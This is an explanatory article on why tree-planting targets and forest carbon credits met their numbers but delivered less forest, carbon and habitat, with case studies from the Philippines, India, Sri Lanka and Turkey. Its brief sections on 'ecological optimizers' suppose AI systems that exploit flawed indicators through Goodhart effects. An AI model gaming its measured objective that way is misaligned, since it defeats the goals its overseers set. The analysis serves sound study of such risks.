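# What failed tree-planting targets and forest carbon offsets show about AI systems that optimize ecosystem indicators

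## What do tree pledges, carbon credits and ecological optimizers measure?

Forests store carbon, shelter wildlife, hold soil in place and supply people with wood, food and water. Nobody can measure all of that at once, so the governments and companies that pay for forests usually set a target for one quantity they can measure, such as trees planted or tonnes of carbon stored. A measurable quantity that stands in for a wider goal is called an indicator.

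Since the 2000s, tree-planting pledges and forest carbon projects have relied heavily on indicators. Planting pledges commit a country or company to a number of trees or hectares. Forest carbon projects sell carbon credits, tradable certificates that each represent one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project says it has kept out of the air or removed from it. Many of these programmes met their numerical goals but delivered much less forest, carbon storage or wildlife than the figures implied. The same indicators would be natural objectives for an AI system that manages land. Whether such a system would fail in the same ways depends a good deal on what each indicator measures.

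### Planting pledges

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) launched its Billion Tree Campaign in 2006. Anyone could take part, and participants reported their own trees. The archived web page of UNEP's *The Billion Tree Campaign* shows a running total of 3,136,782,438 and has separate boxes for the trees a visitor pledges and the trees the visitor has planted, but none for trees that are still alive. In 2011, after the total had passed 12 billion, UNEP handed the campaign to a youth-led charity, Plant-for-the-Planet, which relaunched it in 2018 as the Trillion Tree Campaign.

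The World Economic Forum opened a separate platform, 1t.org, in 2020 to conserve, restore and grow a trillion trees by 2030. *A new alliance to secure the future of forests* (Benioff, Firmenich and Tsao, 2026) reports pledges of over nine billion trees from 93 companies and more than 70 billion from governments, together about 8% of a trillion. These totals count promised trees, and because the goal includes conservation, they can include trees that already stand. For the American chapter, the *1t.org US Impact Report 2024* (2024) lists 59.3 billion pledged trees: 59.0 billion under "restore", 150 million under "conserve" and 84 million under "grow". Only about one pledged tree in 700 is under "grow", so the total may not represent 59 billion new seedlings.

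1t.org also accepts pledges in hectares and converts them at an average of 620 trees per hectare. One company on its list, the drinks maker AJE Group, has pledged to protect 6 million hectares of primary forest. At that rate the pledge would come to 3.7 billion trees, although it doesn't require planting any. In January 2026, Benioff and colleagues announced a successor, the Forest Future Alliance, which is meant to go "beyond numeric commitments".

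The Bonn Challenge measures restoration by land area. Germany and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a network of governments and conservation groups, launched it in 2011. Its goal, according to its *About The Challenge* page, is to bring 150 million hectares of degraded and deforested land "into restoration" by 2020 and 350 million by 2030. Under that wording, a hectare can count once restoration has begun, whatever later grows there. The 150-million-hectare milestone that the Challenge passed in 2017 was an even weaker measure, because it counted pledges. The total pledged is also unclear. The same undated page gives 257 million hectares, while IUCN (2025) gave "over 210 million".

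India had restored 21.76 million hectares by 2020, or 84% of its target, according to an IUCN progress report covered in ANI's *India restores 21.76 million hectares of deforested land*. The global share is much lower, though this measure is broader. In August 2026, IUCN found that the land governments had reported came to 124.3 million hectares, or 10.4% of the 1.2 billion they had promised under four UN frameworks. Farge (2026), in *Countries fall far short of pledges to restore stricken land, report shows*, described this land as restored, but DevelopmentAid's *Countries call for integrated land, climate and biodiversity action at UNCCD COP17* (2026) gives the fuller category as land under "restoration, rehabilitation or improved management". South Asia's 37.8 million hectares came mostly from farming and land-productivity measures, so some of the restored hectares are probably better-managed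 farmland. The IUCN report's lead author called the global total a lower bound and asked for stronger national monitoring.

Organizers also convert pledged hectares into estimates of carbon removal. The Bonn Challenge has estimated that restoring the 205.78 million hectares pledged could remove up to 15 billion tons of carbon dioxide, or about 73 tons per hectare. That figure holds only if the land is restored and the trees survive long enough to grow.

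### How an avoided-deforestation project earns credits

A pledge can count something visible, such as a seedling or a fenced field. A project that protects existing forest is harder to measure because it must estimate how much deforestation it prevented. Most of these projects belong to REDD+, the scheme that pays for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, and many sell their credits to companies that buy them voluntarily. The non-profit Verra runs the Verified Carbon Standard, which was the largest independent crediting programme by volume as of 2024, according to Offset Guide's *Verra’s Verified Carbon Standard*.

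The developer of a project first draws its boundary and writes a project description, which an outside auditor checks. The developer also needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened to the forest without the project. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. Under older methods, each developer set its own baseline using past deforestation in a reference area outside the project to predict deforestation inside it without the project. Verra released a replacement method, VM0048, in November 2023. *VM0048 after two years*, by the carbon credit rating company Calyx Global, describes how independent data providers now map the risk of deforestation across a whole jurisdiction and assign each project a share of the loss they expect there. Because the shares must add up to one total, a developer can no longer inflate a baseline just by choosing a convenient reference area.

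The benefit must also be additional, meaning that it would not have occurred without the project. Verra's *VCS Program Definitions* (2025) defines a "free-rider" as an activity that needs no help from the carbon market but receives credits anyway. For avoided deforestation, checking additionality is nearly the same as checking the baseline. If nobody was going to clear the forest, a correct baseline would show almost no loss, and the project would have almost no credits to sell.

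Once the project is running, the developer monitors how much forest is lost inside the boundary. The baseline loss minus the observed loss, multiplied by the carbon in each hectare, gives the gross claim, which is then adjusted twice.

One is for leakage, the deforestation or other harm that a project moves elsewhere instead of preventing. If patrols keep a farmer out of the project and he clears a field just beyond it, total emissions don't fall. Verra therefore defines an emission reduction as net of leakage, and has developers mark out a "leakage belt" around the project where they expect the clearing to move.

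The other concerns permanence, or whether carbon stays stored despite fire, drought, disease or felling. Under Verra's *VCS Standard* (2025), the developer prepares a risk report, and the risk rating determines how many credits go into a buffer pool, a shared reserve that nobody may sell. If a forest burns, Verra cancels credits from the pool to cover the loss, and buyers keep the credits they hold. If the loss was within the developer's control, such as from over-harvesting, the developer gets no further credits until it makes up the deficit. Monitoring for losses must continue for at least 40 years.

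Verra issues credits only after verification, in which an outside party checks that the reported result is accurate and follows the rules. By then, the developer has measured the observed loss ex post, or after the event. In the traditional method, the developer estimates the baseline ex ante, before the outcome is known. Each credit is therefore calculated by subtracting a measured loss from a forecast of the loss that would have occurred without the project.

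Verra changed some of these rules in Version 5 of the standard, published in December 2025. Most projects will have to redo their baselines every five years, and some will be allowed to try insurance instead of the buffer pool. Most of the new requirements take effect on 1 July 2027, six months later than planned, according to Verra's *About VCS Program Version 5*.

### An invented example

Suppose a project covers 10,000 hectares of forest, and clearing one hectare would release 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The baseline predicts a loss of 1% in a year, or 100 hectares. Satellites show a loss of 0.2%, or 20 hectares, and the developer claims credits for the difference. Now suppose that without the project the loss would actually have been 0.3%. The table compares the two calculations, with a 10% deduction for leakage and 15% of the remainder going to the buffer pool.

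| | With the 1% baseline | With the true 0.3% counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the project | 100 ha | 30 ha |
| Observed loss | 20 ha | 20 ha |
| Forest saved | 80 ha | 10 ha |
| Gross claim | 32,000 t | 4,000 t |
| After 10% for leakage | 28,800 t | 3,600 t |
| Held in the buffer pool (15%) | 4,320 t | 540 t |
| Credits for sale | 24,480 | 3,060 |

The gross claim is eight times too high. This factor is the over-crediting ratio, the claimed benefit divided by the independently estimated one:

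over-crediting ratio = (baseline loss − observed loss) ÷ (counterfactual loss − observed loss)

Here the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8. The deductions do not correct this, because they take the same percentage from inflated and accurate claims. The buffer pool could not make up the difference either, since the project has put in only 4,320 credits and the excess after leakage is 25,200. The pool is also meant to cover carbon that a forest stored and then lost, whereas most of this carbon was never at risk.

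The ratio is also very sensitive when the real threat to a forest is small. With a true counterfactual of 0.9%, the same baseline would overstate the benefit by only 14%. At 0.25%, it would credit the project with 16 times the real benefit, and at 0.2% the project would have saved nothing. A modest error in the forecast can therefore cause a very large error in the credits. Researchers have since measured over-crediting in many real projects.

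Under this formula, a developer can add 20 hectares to the claim either by cutting the observed loss from 0.2% to zero or by raising the baseline from 1% to 1.2%. Cutting the loss takes patrols, land rights and money, but raising the baseline may only require choosing a different reference area.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used as a target. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. People have since applied the law to school tests, hospital waiting lists and much else, often without explaining how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

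In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, an indicator equals the goal plus some error, so picking the highest scores also tends to pick large errors. For example, a fund might rank restoration sites by a satellite estimate of carbon gain. If the average site scores 100 tonnes per hectare and the top site scores 160, the best guess for the top site's true gain is only 130, assuming that the errors vary as much as the true gains and both follow a normal distribution. This happens even if no one cheats and the satellite estimates are right on average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

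An *extremal* failure occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes. Suppose surveys of natural woodland find more bird species where there is more carbon. A manager who maximizes carbon may end up with close rows of a single fast-growing tree species. The surveys never covered a forest like that, so its additional carbon may not come with more bird species.

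A *causal* failure occurs when intervening breaks the link between indicator and goal. Tree cover and full streams may occur together across a landscape because both depend on rain. Planting trees on a dry hillside increases tree cover without bringing rain. The manager could have measured both tree cover and streamflow perfectly and still been wrong about what planting would do.

In the *adversarial* case, other people with goals of their own respond to the indicator. Calyx Global's *The ICVCM endorsement of project REDD* says that developers were able to "gerrymander" their reference areas under Verra's older rules, despite guidelines meant to prevent it. Choosing a reference area that is losing its forest quickly gives a project a higher baseline and therefore more credits, without any change on the ground.

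The four often occur together, and the size of an error is not enough to tell which of them produced it. In the invented example, the ratio of eight could come from a developer who searched for a reference area that made the project look good. It could also come from honest developers whose estimates were unbiased, if only those with high estimates found the project worth starting. A ban on gerrymandering reference areas would prevent the first kind of error but not the second.

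### Ecological optimizers

An ecological optimizer is an AI system that chooses or recommends actions to raise an ecosystem indicator. It might decide which parcels of land a conservation fund should buy, which species to plant on them or where to send patrols, with stored carbon, forest area or a biodiversity index as its score. Researchers have already built some such systems. The definition includes systems that only recommend, because an official who approves every recommendation without careful review has in effect let the system choose.

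A system that only measures forests, such as software that sorts satellite images into forest and cleared land, falls outside the definition of an ecological optimizer. So do the maps that developers must now use under VM0048, which only forecast where deforestation is likely. Verra's *Availability of Allocated Deforestation Risk Maps* describes these maps. A mistake in one is an ordinary forecasting error as long as nobody uses it to choose a project site. But a developer can compare the maps with local knowledge and place a project where they seem to overstate the risk. The map and the developer together then do what an optimizer could do alone, which is search for places where the indicator is high and find the ones where it is wrong.

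Manheim and Garrabrant argue that these effects matter more as optimization of the indicator becomes more powerful, and they single out AI for that reason. Which variants arise depends on what the system is allowed to do. The regressional and extremal variants can arise even if the system only selects among existing parcels. If it also decides what to plant or fell, it intervenes in the forest, and the causal variant becomes possible. The adversarial variant requires other people, such as landowners who work out what the system rewards and arrange their land to suit it.

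## What happens when success is counted in trees planted?

A count of trees planted measures an input, and it can only rise because nobody subtracts the seedlings that die. Outcomes such as standing forest, stored carbon and habitat take much longer to appear. *Predicting the long-term social and ecological impacts of tree-planting programs* (2021) points out that plantations can take decades to mature, while most projects that support them are fairly short. A programme that has to report results every year will therefore usually have little to report except the number of seedlings planted.

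### How many planted trees survive?

The best regional estimate comes from *The road to recovery* (Banin, Raine and colleagues, 2023), which combined published studies with unpublished records from restoration groups in tropical and subtropical Asia. The data cover 221,199 trees of 625 species at 176 sites, 148 of which had survival records. It excluded studies that followed the trees for less than six months and studies of purely commercial plantings of a single exotic species.

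| Time after planting | Sites with data | Average share of trees dead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 93 | 18% | 15–22% |
| 2 years | 66 | 26% | 20–33% |
| 3 years | 33 | 33% | 21–50% |
| 4 years | 20 | 29% | 23–36% |
| 5–10 years | 26 | 44% | 40–49% |
| More than 10 years | 14 | 48% | 37–61% |

Dead trees don't come back, so the dip in year four can only mean that the table's figures for different years come from different sites, not from one group of trees as it ages. The median study also lasted just two years, and only 28% of the sites had a census five or more years after planting.

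Five to ten years after planting, 31% of trees planted under existing forest had died, compared with 54% of those planted on open, degraded land. In the first three years, differences between sites accounted for 25% to 47% of the variation in deaths, while differences between species accounted for less than 7%. Survival therefore seems to depend heavily on where seedlings are planted, which a national total of seedlings doesn't show.

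Some deaths are normal, since trees in a growing stand crowd each other out. But somebody monitored these plantings and so probably looked after them, and mass campaigns may well lose a larger share of their trees.

Survival is also an incomplete measure of what planting achieved, because some forest grows back by itself. Banin and colleagues compared planted plots with neighbouring unplanted plots that had been recovering for the same time, about 20 years on average. The planted plots held more carbon and more tree species on average, but the differences were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Planted plots added basal area, the combined cross-sectional area of their trunks, faster than unplanted ones. Planting can therefore speed up recovery, but even a count of living trees would overstate the benefit where the forest was already returning.

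### From ministry to hillside in the Philippines

The Philippine government launched its National Greening Program in 2011 to plant 1.5 billion trees on 1.5 million hectares by 2016. It later extended the programme to 2028. The Department of Environment and Natural Resources (DENR) ran it, and community groups did most of the planting under contract. The programme succeeded on paper, as DENR's annual reports add up to 1.66 million hectares by the end of 2016, and its seedling count had passed 1.5 billion by 2017.

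The Commission on Audit's *National Greening Program* (2019), however, found that the country's forest cover grew by only 177,441 hectares between 2010 and 2015, or 12% of the target. About half of the gain was closed forest, which state auditors attributed to natural growth. They attributed the gain in open forest, roughly 90,000 hectares, to new plantations.

Dead seedlings explain only part of the gap. The programme planned to use about 28% of its land for coffee, cacao, rubber, fruit and similar crops. These counted towards the planting target, but the national mapping agency does not classify them as forest. Many of the youngest trees may also have been too small to show up in the 2015 figures.

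The most useful part of the audit explains how a national target became instructions for particular sites. The president signed the order in February 2011, when that year's budget was already final and included no money for surveying sites. DENR still committed to planting 100,000 hectares by the end of the year. Field officers told the auditors that headquarters had treated their lists of possible sites as promises, while headquarters said the targets had come from the field.

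Crews therefore planted in 2011 without any survey. Surveys had funding from 2012, but most field offices only drew maps and did no planning. Officers often estimated the boundaries because walking them was difficult and dangerous, and the maps included land where trees could not grow. There was no budget for soil tests until 2019. DENR's own monitoring later identified sites where nearly everything planted had died because the ground was too steep or otherwise unsuitable. On one 60-hectare site, every seedling died because the species did not suit the place.

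The annual schedule also gave community groups only six months to raise seedlings, though they said they needed at least a year to raise good ones. Many had to buy from private nurseries, some several hours away by road, and seedlings dry out and get damaged on long journeys. Some volunteers left seedlings by the roadside, and others planted them with the plastic pots still on. These seedlings could still be counted unless someone went back to check.

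DENR also fit more trees on the same land by reducing the standard spacing for fast-growing species, which raised the number of seedlings per hectare from 500 to 1,667. One local office told the auditors that densities were increased to reach the target.

### What happened after the contracts ended

The programme also measured survival. A community group received its final payment only if 85% of its trees were alive, and DENR certified each site at the end of the third year. Survival is a better indicator than the number of seedlings planted, but groups had to keep spare seedlings and replace dead trees, so a site could pass with trees that had been in the ground for only a year or two.

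Funding ended after certification. If the group had no legal rights to the land, the site went back to DENR, which had about one forest ranger for every 3,000 hectares. Nobody cut the tall cogon grass that smothers young trees. The auditors found that across 940 such sites, all certified at 85% survival or more, average survival had fallen to 52% by 2018.

For the sites planted in 2015, average survival was only 37% about a year after certification. Typhoons in 2018 could explain some of the losses, since one district they hit reported survival of 20% to 56% across its sites. But some certificates may have been wrong from the start. Each field officer had to cover 443 to 736 hectares, and officers admitted they estimated areas when they could not walk a whole site. Some offices inspected every site, while others checked a random 5% to 10%.

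The reporting system also introduced errors. Staff typed figures by hand at each level, and the database held 3,219 sites with an area of zero and 29 with a negative area. DENR's published total for 2011 to 2018 was 431,659 hectares higher than the total in its mapping records, partly because some sites were missing from those records. Two regions had claimed the same site, and neither could see the other's maps.

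Corporate sponsors reported similar numbers. The conglomerate Aboitiz Equity Ventures reported 254,574 seedlings over three years, and the number of volunteers for two of those years. At the company's request, DENR checked eight of the 20 sites from the first year. Three had reached 85% survival, four ranged from 6% to 80%, and DENR gave no figure for the last. The SM Foundation, a retail group's charity, reported that four of its 16 sites had failed. Both sponsors deserve some credit, because without these results the public record would contain only seedlings, hectares and volunteers.

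The auditors did not choose their sites at random, and they cautioned that their findings show these problems existed but not how common they were. DENR disputed that rushing had caused waste. It pointed to the jobs the programme had created and the communities that wanted it to continue. The auditors agreed that it should continue, with changes.

*PHL greening program falls below government's target*, from the state research institute PIDS, describes an earlier audit that had already criticized DENR for evaluating only hectares and seedlings. The audit put survival in a 2012 sample at 61%. Ramon Paje, the environment secretary at the time, said in the Inquirer's *Tree planting, surveys DENR's top programs* that he could not accept that the programme was a failure.

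According to DENR, a later secretary, Roy Cimatu, announced that he would remove field officers whose sites fell below 85% survival. This shifted the pressure from planting trees to keeping them alive, but it also gave the offices that measured survival a strong reason to report at least 85%.

The Philippine government now advertises 1.8 billion seedlings on two million hectares. In PCIJ's *National Greenwashing Program* (2025), an investigation by a Philippine journalism centre, the former official who designed the programme's manual admits that the land does not have the thriving native forests shown in the brochure.

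### Decades of planting in Himachal Pradesh

Weak administration may explain some of the Philippine failures, but it is a less convincing explanation in Himachal Pradesh, a state in the Indian Himalaya with a reputation for good government, a well-funded forest department and decades of planting experience. Coleman, Schultz and colleagues (2021) chose the state for their study, *Limited effects of tree planting on forest canopy cover and rural livelihoods*, because they expected planting to succeed there if it succeeded anywhere in India.

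Researchers mapped 430 government plantations in one district with help from local people. They used satellite images from six dates between 1991 and 2018 to estimate how much of each plantation had dense canopy, meaning that tree crowns covered more than 40% of the ground. They then compared the plantations before and after planting, allowing for changes in the surrounding villages over the same period.

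On average, planting did not increase the area of dense canopy, and plantations more than 20 years old had no more dense canopy than new ones. There was no clear decline before planting, so the data don't suggest that planting halted one. The area of broadleaf trees, which villagers prefer for firewood and fodder, was about 10% lower in 20-year-old plantations than in new ones. In a survey of 2,400 households, 42% had used at least one plantation for firewood, fodder or grazing, but only 9% of those users described their dependence on plantations as medium or high.

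The 40% threshold makes the canopy measure rather coarse. A plantation that went from bare ground to 35% cover would show no gain, and neither would one that thickened from 50% to 70%. So the result is strong evidence that planting did not create much new dense forest, but weaker evidence that it stored no extra carbon.

A second study, *Predicting wasteful spending in tree planting programs in Indian Himalaya* (Rana, Fleischman and colleagues, 2022), helps to explain the result. It uses spending records that are normally secret but became available because a state legislator asked about them. The records covered 2,024 plantations and $5.67 million in spending between 2016 and 2019. About 38% of the money went to forest that already had more than 40% canopy cover, and another 48% went to land with few or no trees. Only 14% went to thin, degraded forest, where the researchers thought planting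 was most likely to help.

Rana and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on past changes in 16,674 blocks of forest and used it to predict where tree cover would decline. About 60% of the spending went to places where the predicted chance of loss was above 50%. From this result and the spending pattern, they concluded that more than half the budget was probably wasted.

That conclusion is uncertain, partly because the model was right only 64% of the time and recognized only half of the blocks that had not lost cover. The researchers also knew which block each plantation was in but not its exact boundary. Some treeless land is also a reasonable place to start a forest. The spending in dense forest is harder to justify. Foresters sometimes fill gaps there or replace felled trees, but the state has banned commercial felling since 1986, and most of the planting used species that were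 already common.

### Mangroves in Sri Lanka and saplings in Turkey

After the 2004 tsunami, charities and government agencies rushed to plant mangroves along Sri Lanka's coast to protect it against future waves. *Have mangrove restoration projects worked?* (Kodikara, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017) surveyed the planting in all the country's lagoons and estuaries. The survey examined soil and vegetation and included questions to the people involved.

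Published summaries give very different failure rates depending on whether they count projects, land area or saplings. The Society for Ecological Restoration's *Sri Lanka* reports that more than 2,000 hectares were planted and that over 80% of projects failed. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Mangrove Restoration Frustration* reports that mangroves were regrowing on about 20% of the land planted. The UN Decade on Ecosystem Restoration puts sapling survival at only about 3%. The last two figures could both be right, since a few surviving saplings, with some natural regrowth, can begin to cover a site. A programme could therefore report whichever measure looked best without saying anything false.

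The main problem was location. Mangroves grow only within a narrow range of tidal flooding, and *Have mangrove restoration projects worked?* reports that most of the sites had the wrong elevation or water flow. At one failed site, people had planted seedlings in water too deep for them, where mangroves had not grown before.

Technical guidance seems to have helped. Across 23 sites summarized by Conservation Evidence, a database of research on conservation measures, average survival was 46% where planters had used guidance and zero where they had not. This was not an experiment, and groups that sought guidance may have been more careful in other ways, but so large a difference would be hard to explain if the guidance had done nothing.

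Turkey's government organized its campaign around the number 11, planting 11 million saplings on 11 November 2019, starting at 11:11 in the morning. The planting took three hours across 2,023 locations, according to *Türkiye plants millions of trees to set the world record* (2019), from UNCCD, the UN body that deals with desertification. With a single nationwide start time, planters could not adjust to local differences in climate or soil moisture.

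In Duvar English's *90 pct of 11 mln tree saplings planted by gov't 'died'* (2020), Şükrü Durmuş, head of the agriculture and forestry workers' union, said 90% of the saplings had died. He based this on checks in several areas and blamed unskilled planters. The newspaper also attributed the deaths to planting in the wrong season. But the agriculture minister told reporters that 95% of the saplings had taken root, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkey aims to plant 82 million saplings by November* (2020).

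Neither figure is conclusive. The union's checks did not cover the whole country, and the ministry was judging its own campaign. The minister was also speaking in January, about ten weeks after planting and before the saplings had gone through a summer. An independent count at a random sample of the 2,023 locations a year or two later would have been much more informative than either. By January the minister had already announced the next target, 82 million saplings by November.

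### How much of the failure came from the target?

None of these cases includes a similar programme without a planting target, so nobody can say exactly what share of the losses the targets caused. The evidence supports some explanations better than others.

How the Philippine programme divided its money looks more important than a simple lack of funds. The programme had the country's largest reforestation budget ever, and in Himachal Pradesh, spending on planting rose even as the area planted each year fell. Seedlings received 34% of the Philippine budget for 2011 to 2019, maintenance and protection 24%, and surveys and planning only 3%. Maintenance payments were the same for a site beside a road as for one two days' walk away. A planting target encourages this kind of budget because seedlings add to the count immediately and weeding adds nothing to it.

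Insecure land rights caused separate damage. About half of the Philippine land planted between 2013 and 2016 had no community with long-term rights to it, and a group that might lose a site to another bidder had little reason to keep weeding it unpaid. This problem would exist without a target, but the target made it worse because too few groups had land rights to fill the quota, and DENR went ahead on land where no group had them. Legal title isn't a complete solution. Davao Today's *National Greenwashing Program* reports high forest loss at programme sites on land that Indigenous communities legally own.

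Corruption is the hardest explanation to assess. The Philippine auditors described seedling purchases as the part of the programme most vulnerable to fraud and noted that officials had faced charges, but they did not estimate how much money went missing. They also investigated a rumour that community groups were burning their own sites to get new funds. They saw no motive, because a group whose trees burned had to replace them and could lose its payment. Haste probably increased the opportunities for fraud, since groups with too little time to grow seedlings had to buy them from suppliers.

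Most of the direct evidence against the target is testimony. Philippine field officers said the quotas were beyond their capacity and that headquarters had ignored their warnings. In India, both research teams suspected that forest officials put planting targets ahead of long-term growth, but neither tested this directly.

In the Philippines, certified sites planted in 2011 averaged 58% survival in 2018, compared with 37% for those planted in 2015. The 2011 trees were planted without surveys, so they should have done worst if rushing was the main problem. However, the comparison includes only sites that had passed the 85% test, and the worst sites from 2011 had probably already dropped out.

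### Where the trees survived

The successful Philippine groups had reasons to care about the trees after the contract ended. The Holy Trinity cooperative in Isabela province borrowed money from the provincial government and started its nursery a year before DENR approved its contract. This let it sell the programme its own seedlings at a profit of about 3 pesos each. By the end of 2018 it had planted 1.6 million of them and owned assets worth 11.5 million pesos, including vehicles for reaching its sites. It was one of the groups that could afford to replant when typhoons hit the province.

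Raising seedlings before having a contract was risky. In Agusan del Sur, 24 groups also did this, and then the government cut the 2019 budget. At the time of the audit, they had not been able to start their new plantations.

Land rights worked best when combined with a source of income. Some groups held renewable 25-year agreements that let them apply for permits to cut timber. Those growing falcata, a fast-growing timber tree, kept tending their sites without further payment because they expected to sell the wood. Groups in protected areas had similar agreements but could not cut the native trees they planted, and many said the fruit trees they could harvest did not earn them enough to live on.

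The auditors noticed that sites with high survival tended to be timber plantations. Those trees will keep survival counts high for about ten years, until the owners are ready to cut them down. DENR was drafting rules that would require the groups to harvest in rotation and set aside part of the income for replanting.

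## What harm did plantations do that their targets did not count?

The timber stands that did well in the Philippine survival counts were plantations, which are crops of trees, usually of one species and one age, grown for harvest. A plantation can meet its target, with living trees on every promised hectare, and still leave less wildlife, water or stored carbon than another use of the same land would have.

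### Why targets favour plantations

Most restoration pledges count hectares, and the usual definition of forest is broad. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) counts as forest any area larger than half a hectare with trees at least five metres tall and canopy covering more than 10% of the ground. Rows of eucalyptus for a paper mill normally qualify, so a government that plants them can report restored forest and also sell the wood. Letting forest grow back naturally is cheaper and technically easier, but it doesn't provide a regular harvest.

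A target for fast carbon uptake has a similar effect. Eucalyptus and acacia can absorb up to 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year. The ecologist William Bond told Mongabay (2023) that carbon funding would probably go to new pine and eucalyptus plantations because they store carbon more quickly than native fruit trees.

Harvesting, typically every 10 to 20 years, removes most of the carbon a plantation has stored. Suppose a plantation takes up 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year and its owner fells it every ten years. It will hold 50 tonnes per hectare just before felling, almost none just afterwards, and about 25 on average over the cycle. Most of the wood becomes paper and chipboard, which release their carbon as they decay. A natural tropical forest can keep gaining carbon for about 70 years, so a programme that reports after ten would measure the plantation at its peak and the natural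 forest near its start.

### What countries pledged to plant

*Restoring natural forests is the best way to remove atmospheric carbon* (Lewis, Wheeler and Mitchard, 2019) examined the pledges of 43 tropical and subtropical countries under the Bonn Challenge and similar schemes. In The Conversation, Lewis and Wheeler put the total pledged at 292 million hectares. Only 24 countries had published detailed plans, but their plans covered two thirds of the area. These countries allocated 45% of that land to plantations, 21% to agroforestry, which mixes crops with useful trees, and 34% to natural forest.

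The researchers then estimated how much carbon the Bonn Challenge's full 350 million hectares would gain by 2100 under different plans. They used published figures for species suited to each country and subtracted the carbon already on the land.

| Use of the 350 million hectares | Carbon gained by 2100 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| All natural forest | 42 |
| Pledged mix, with the natural forest protected | 16 |
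| All agroforestry | 6.8 |
| Pledged mix, with the natural forest converted to energy crops after 2050 | 3 |
| All plantations | 1.1 |

Per hectare, this comes to about 120 tonnes of carbon for natural forest, 19 for agroforestry and 3 for plantations. Plantations would therefore occupy 45% of the pledged land but supply about 3% of the carbon.

The plantation figure is so low because the average plantation holds little more carbon than the degraded land it replaced. This also makes the figure sensitive to assumptions. Harvesting less often or using the wood in long-lasting products would raise it. But even if plantations gained five times as much carbon as Lewis and colleagues estimated, they would gain only an eighth as much as natural forest. A weakness of the natural forest figure is that it assumes nobody clears the new forest before 2100.

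### Fewer species and more erosion

Fangyuan Hua and colleagues compared restored native forests with simple plantations, using almost 26,000 records from 264 studies in 53 countries. According to the University of Cambridge, where Hua did the research, native forests supported more biodiversity, stored more carbon above ground, protected the soil better and left more water for streams. Plantations fell furthest short on erosion control.

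Native forests support more wildlife than plantations because their many kinds of trees, shrubs and herbs provide varied food and shelter. Plantation managers often remove plants that compete with the crop and slow its growth. In Chile, pooled field studies suggest that a native forest site has 14% to 41% more plant species than a comparable plantation.

These comparisons are between plantations and native forests. A plantation on an exhausted field may well have more species than the field did, so surveys before and after planting would show a gain. The loss is relative to the native forest that could have grown there, and detecting it requires an estimate of what that forest would have been like. Plantations don't seem to catch up simply by aging, since Hua and colleagues found that many old plantations no longer used for wood still performed worse than native forests.

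### Less water in rivers

Trees draw water from the soil and release it through their leaves. Their canopies also catch rain, some of which evaporates before it reaches the ground. Both processes leave less water for rivers.

Bentley and Coomes (2020), in *Partial river flow recovery with forest age is rare in the decades*, combined results from 43 river catchments in 13 countries. Each result compared the flow after new forest grew with an estimate of the flow without it. Researchers based that estimate either on a similar catchment without new forest or on how the same river had responded to rainfall before the forest grew. Annual flow was 23% lower after five years and 38% lower after 25. Most rivers did not recover even partly. In the nine that did, the reduction was greatest when the trees were about 15 years old on average. A few rivers dried up, according to the University of Cambridge.

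People had planted the forest in 38 of the 43 catchments, so the results are weak evidence about natural regrowth. They also don't isolate the harm of choosing a plantation over a native forest, which would have used more water than open land too. Hua and colleagues' comparison of plantations with native forests is more useful for that. Fast-growing plantations left less water, and the difference was more serious in dry climates.

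*Large‐Scale Forestation Aggravates Water Supply Decline* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a global review in which annual river flow fell in 60% of watersheds with new forest but rose in 30%. One possible reason for the increases is that trees help more rain soak into badly degraded soil. Some of the water that trees release also falls as rain downwind, so part of the water lost from one valley may reach another.

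China has planted more forest than any other country. Sun and colleagues found that new forest was the main cause of large declines in river flow in about half of the 112 watersheds they studied there. In their models of 168 large basins, however, new forest worsened the decline in over 80% but had a larger effect than climate change in only about 17 basins.

### Darker land that absorbs more heat

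Trees are usually darker than grass, sand or snow, so planting them lowers the land's albedo, the share of sunlight it reflects. The land then absorbs more heat, and in some places this warming cancels the whole benefit of the carbon the trees store.

In *Accounting for albedo change to identify climate-positive tree cover restoration* (2024), Hasler, Williams and colleagues converted the change in reflected sunlight into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide and mapped the net effect across most of the world's land. Including this change lowered the median benefit of restoring tree cover from 220 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare to 100. The problem was worse in dry regions than in the snowy north, which had been the main concern of earlier research. New trees would cause net warming on 72% of the land in temperate grasslands, savannas and shrublands, compared with 34% in boreal forests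 and 3% in moist tropical forests.

Hasler and colleagues also applied these estimates to published maps of land where trees could grow. Restoring all 889 million hectares on one map would give a net benefit equal to 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Restoring only the 311 million hectares where albedo cancels less than half of the carbon benefit would give 90 billion tonnes. Under a target set in hectares, the first plan would score almost three times as high as the second, even though it would do less than half as much for the climate.

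Actual projects tend to be in better places than these maps suggest. Hasler and colleagues found a net climate benefit in 84% of the project area they examined, although albedo cancelled at least a fifth of the carbon benefit in two thirds of the area.

*Accounting for albedo in carbon market protocols* (Riley, Cook-Patton and colleagues, 2025) examined 172 tree-growing projects and found that none of the five crediting standards the projects used accounted for albedo. The median project would lose 18% of its climate benefit to albedo changes. In 21 projects (12%), which were expected to produce 30% of all the credits, these changes would cancel the benefit completely. Another 9% of projects would have a larger climate benefit than their credits implied, because the new trees would make the land reflect more sunlight.

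These estimates come from maps of likely vegetation changes, not from albedo measurements at each site. They also leave out effects on clouds and evaporation, most of which Riley and colleagues expect would add to the benefit. Some of the 21 projects might therefore look better in a fuller calculation. But under the current rules, an auditor could confirm all of a project's carbon even if the project warms the planet.

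### Trees on natural grassland

A savanna is a grassland with scattered trees. The FAO defines forest only by the height and cover of its trees, so a healthy savanna can count as forest. Planners may then decide that it has too few trees, classify it as degraded and mark it for planting. Dense planting shades out the grasses that the ecosystem depends on. According to an article in The Conversation, grassland species disappear quickly under dense tree cover and are slow and difficult to restore.

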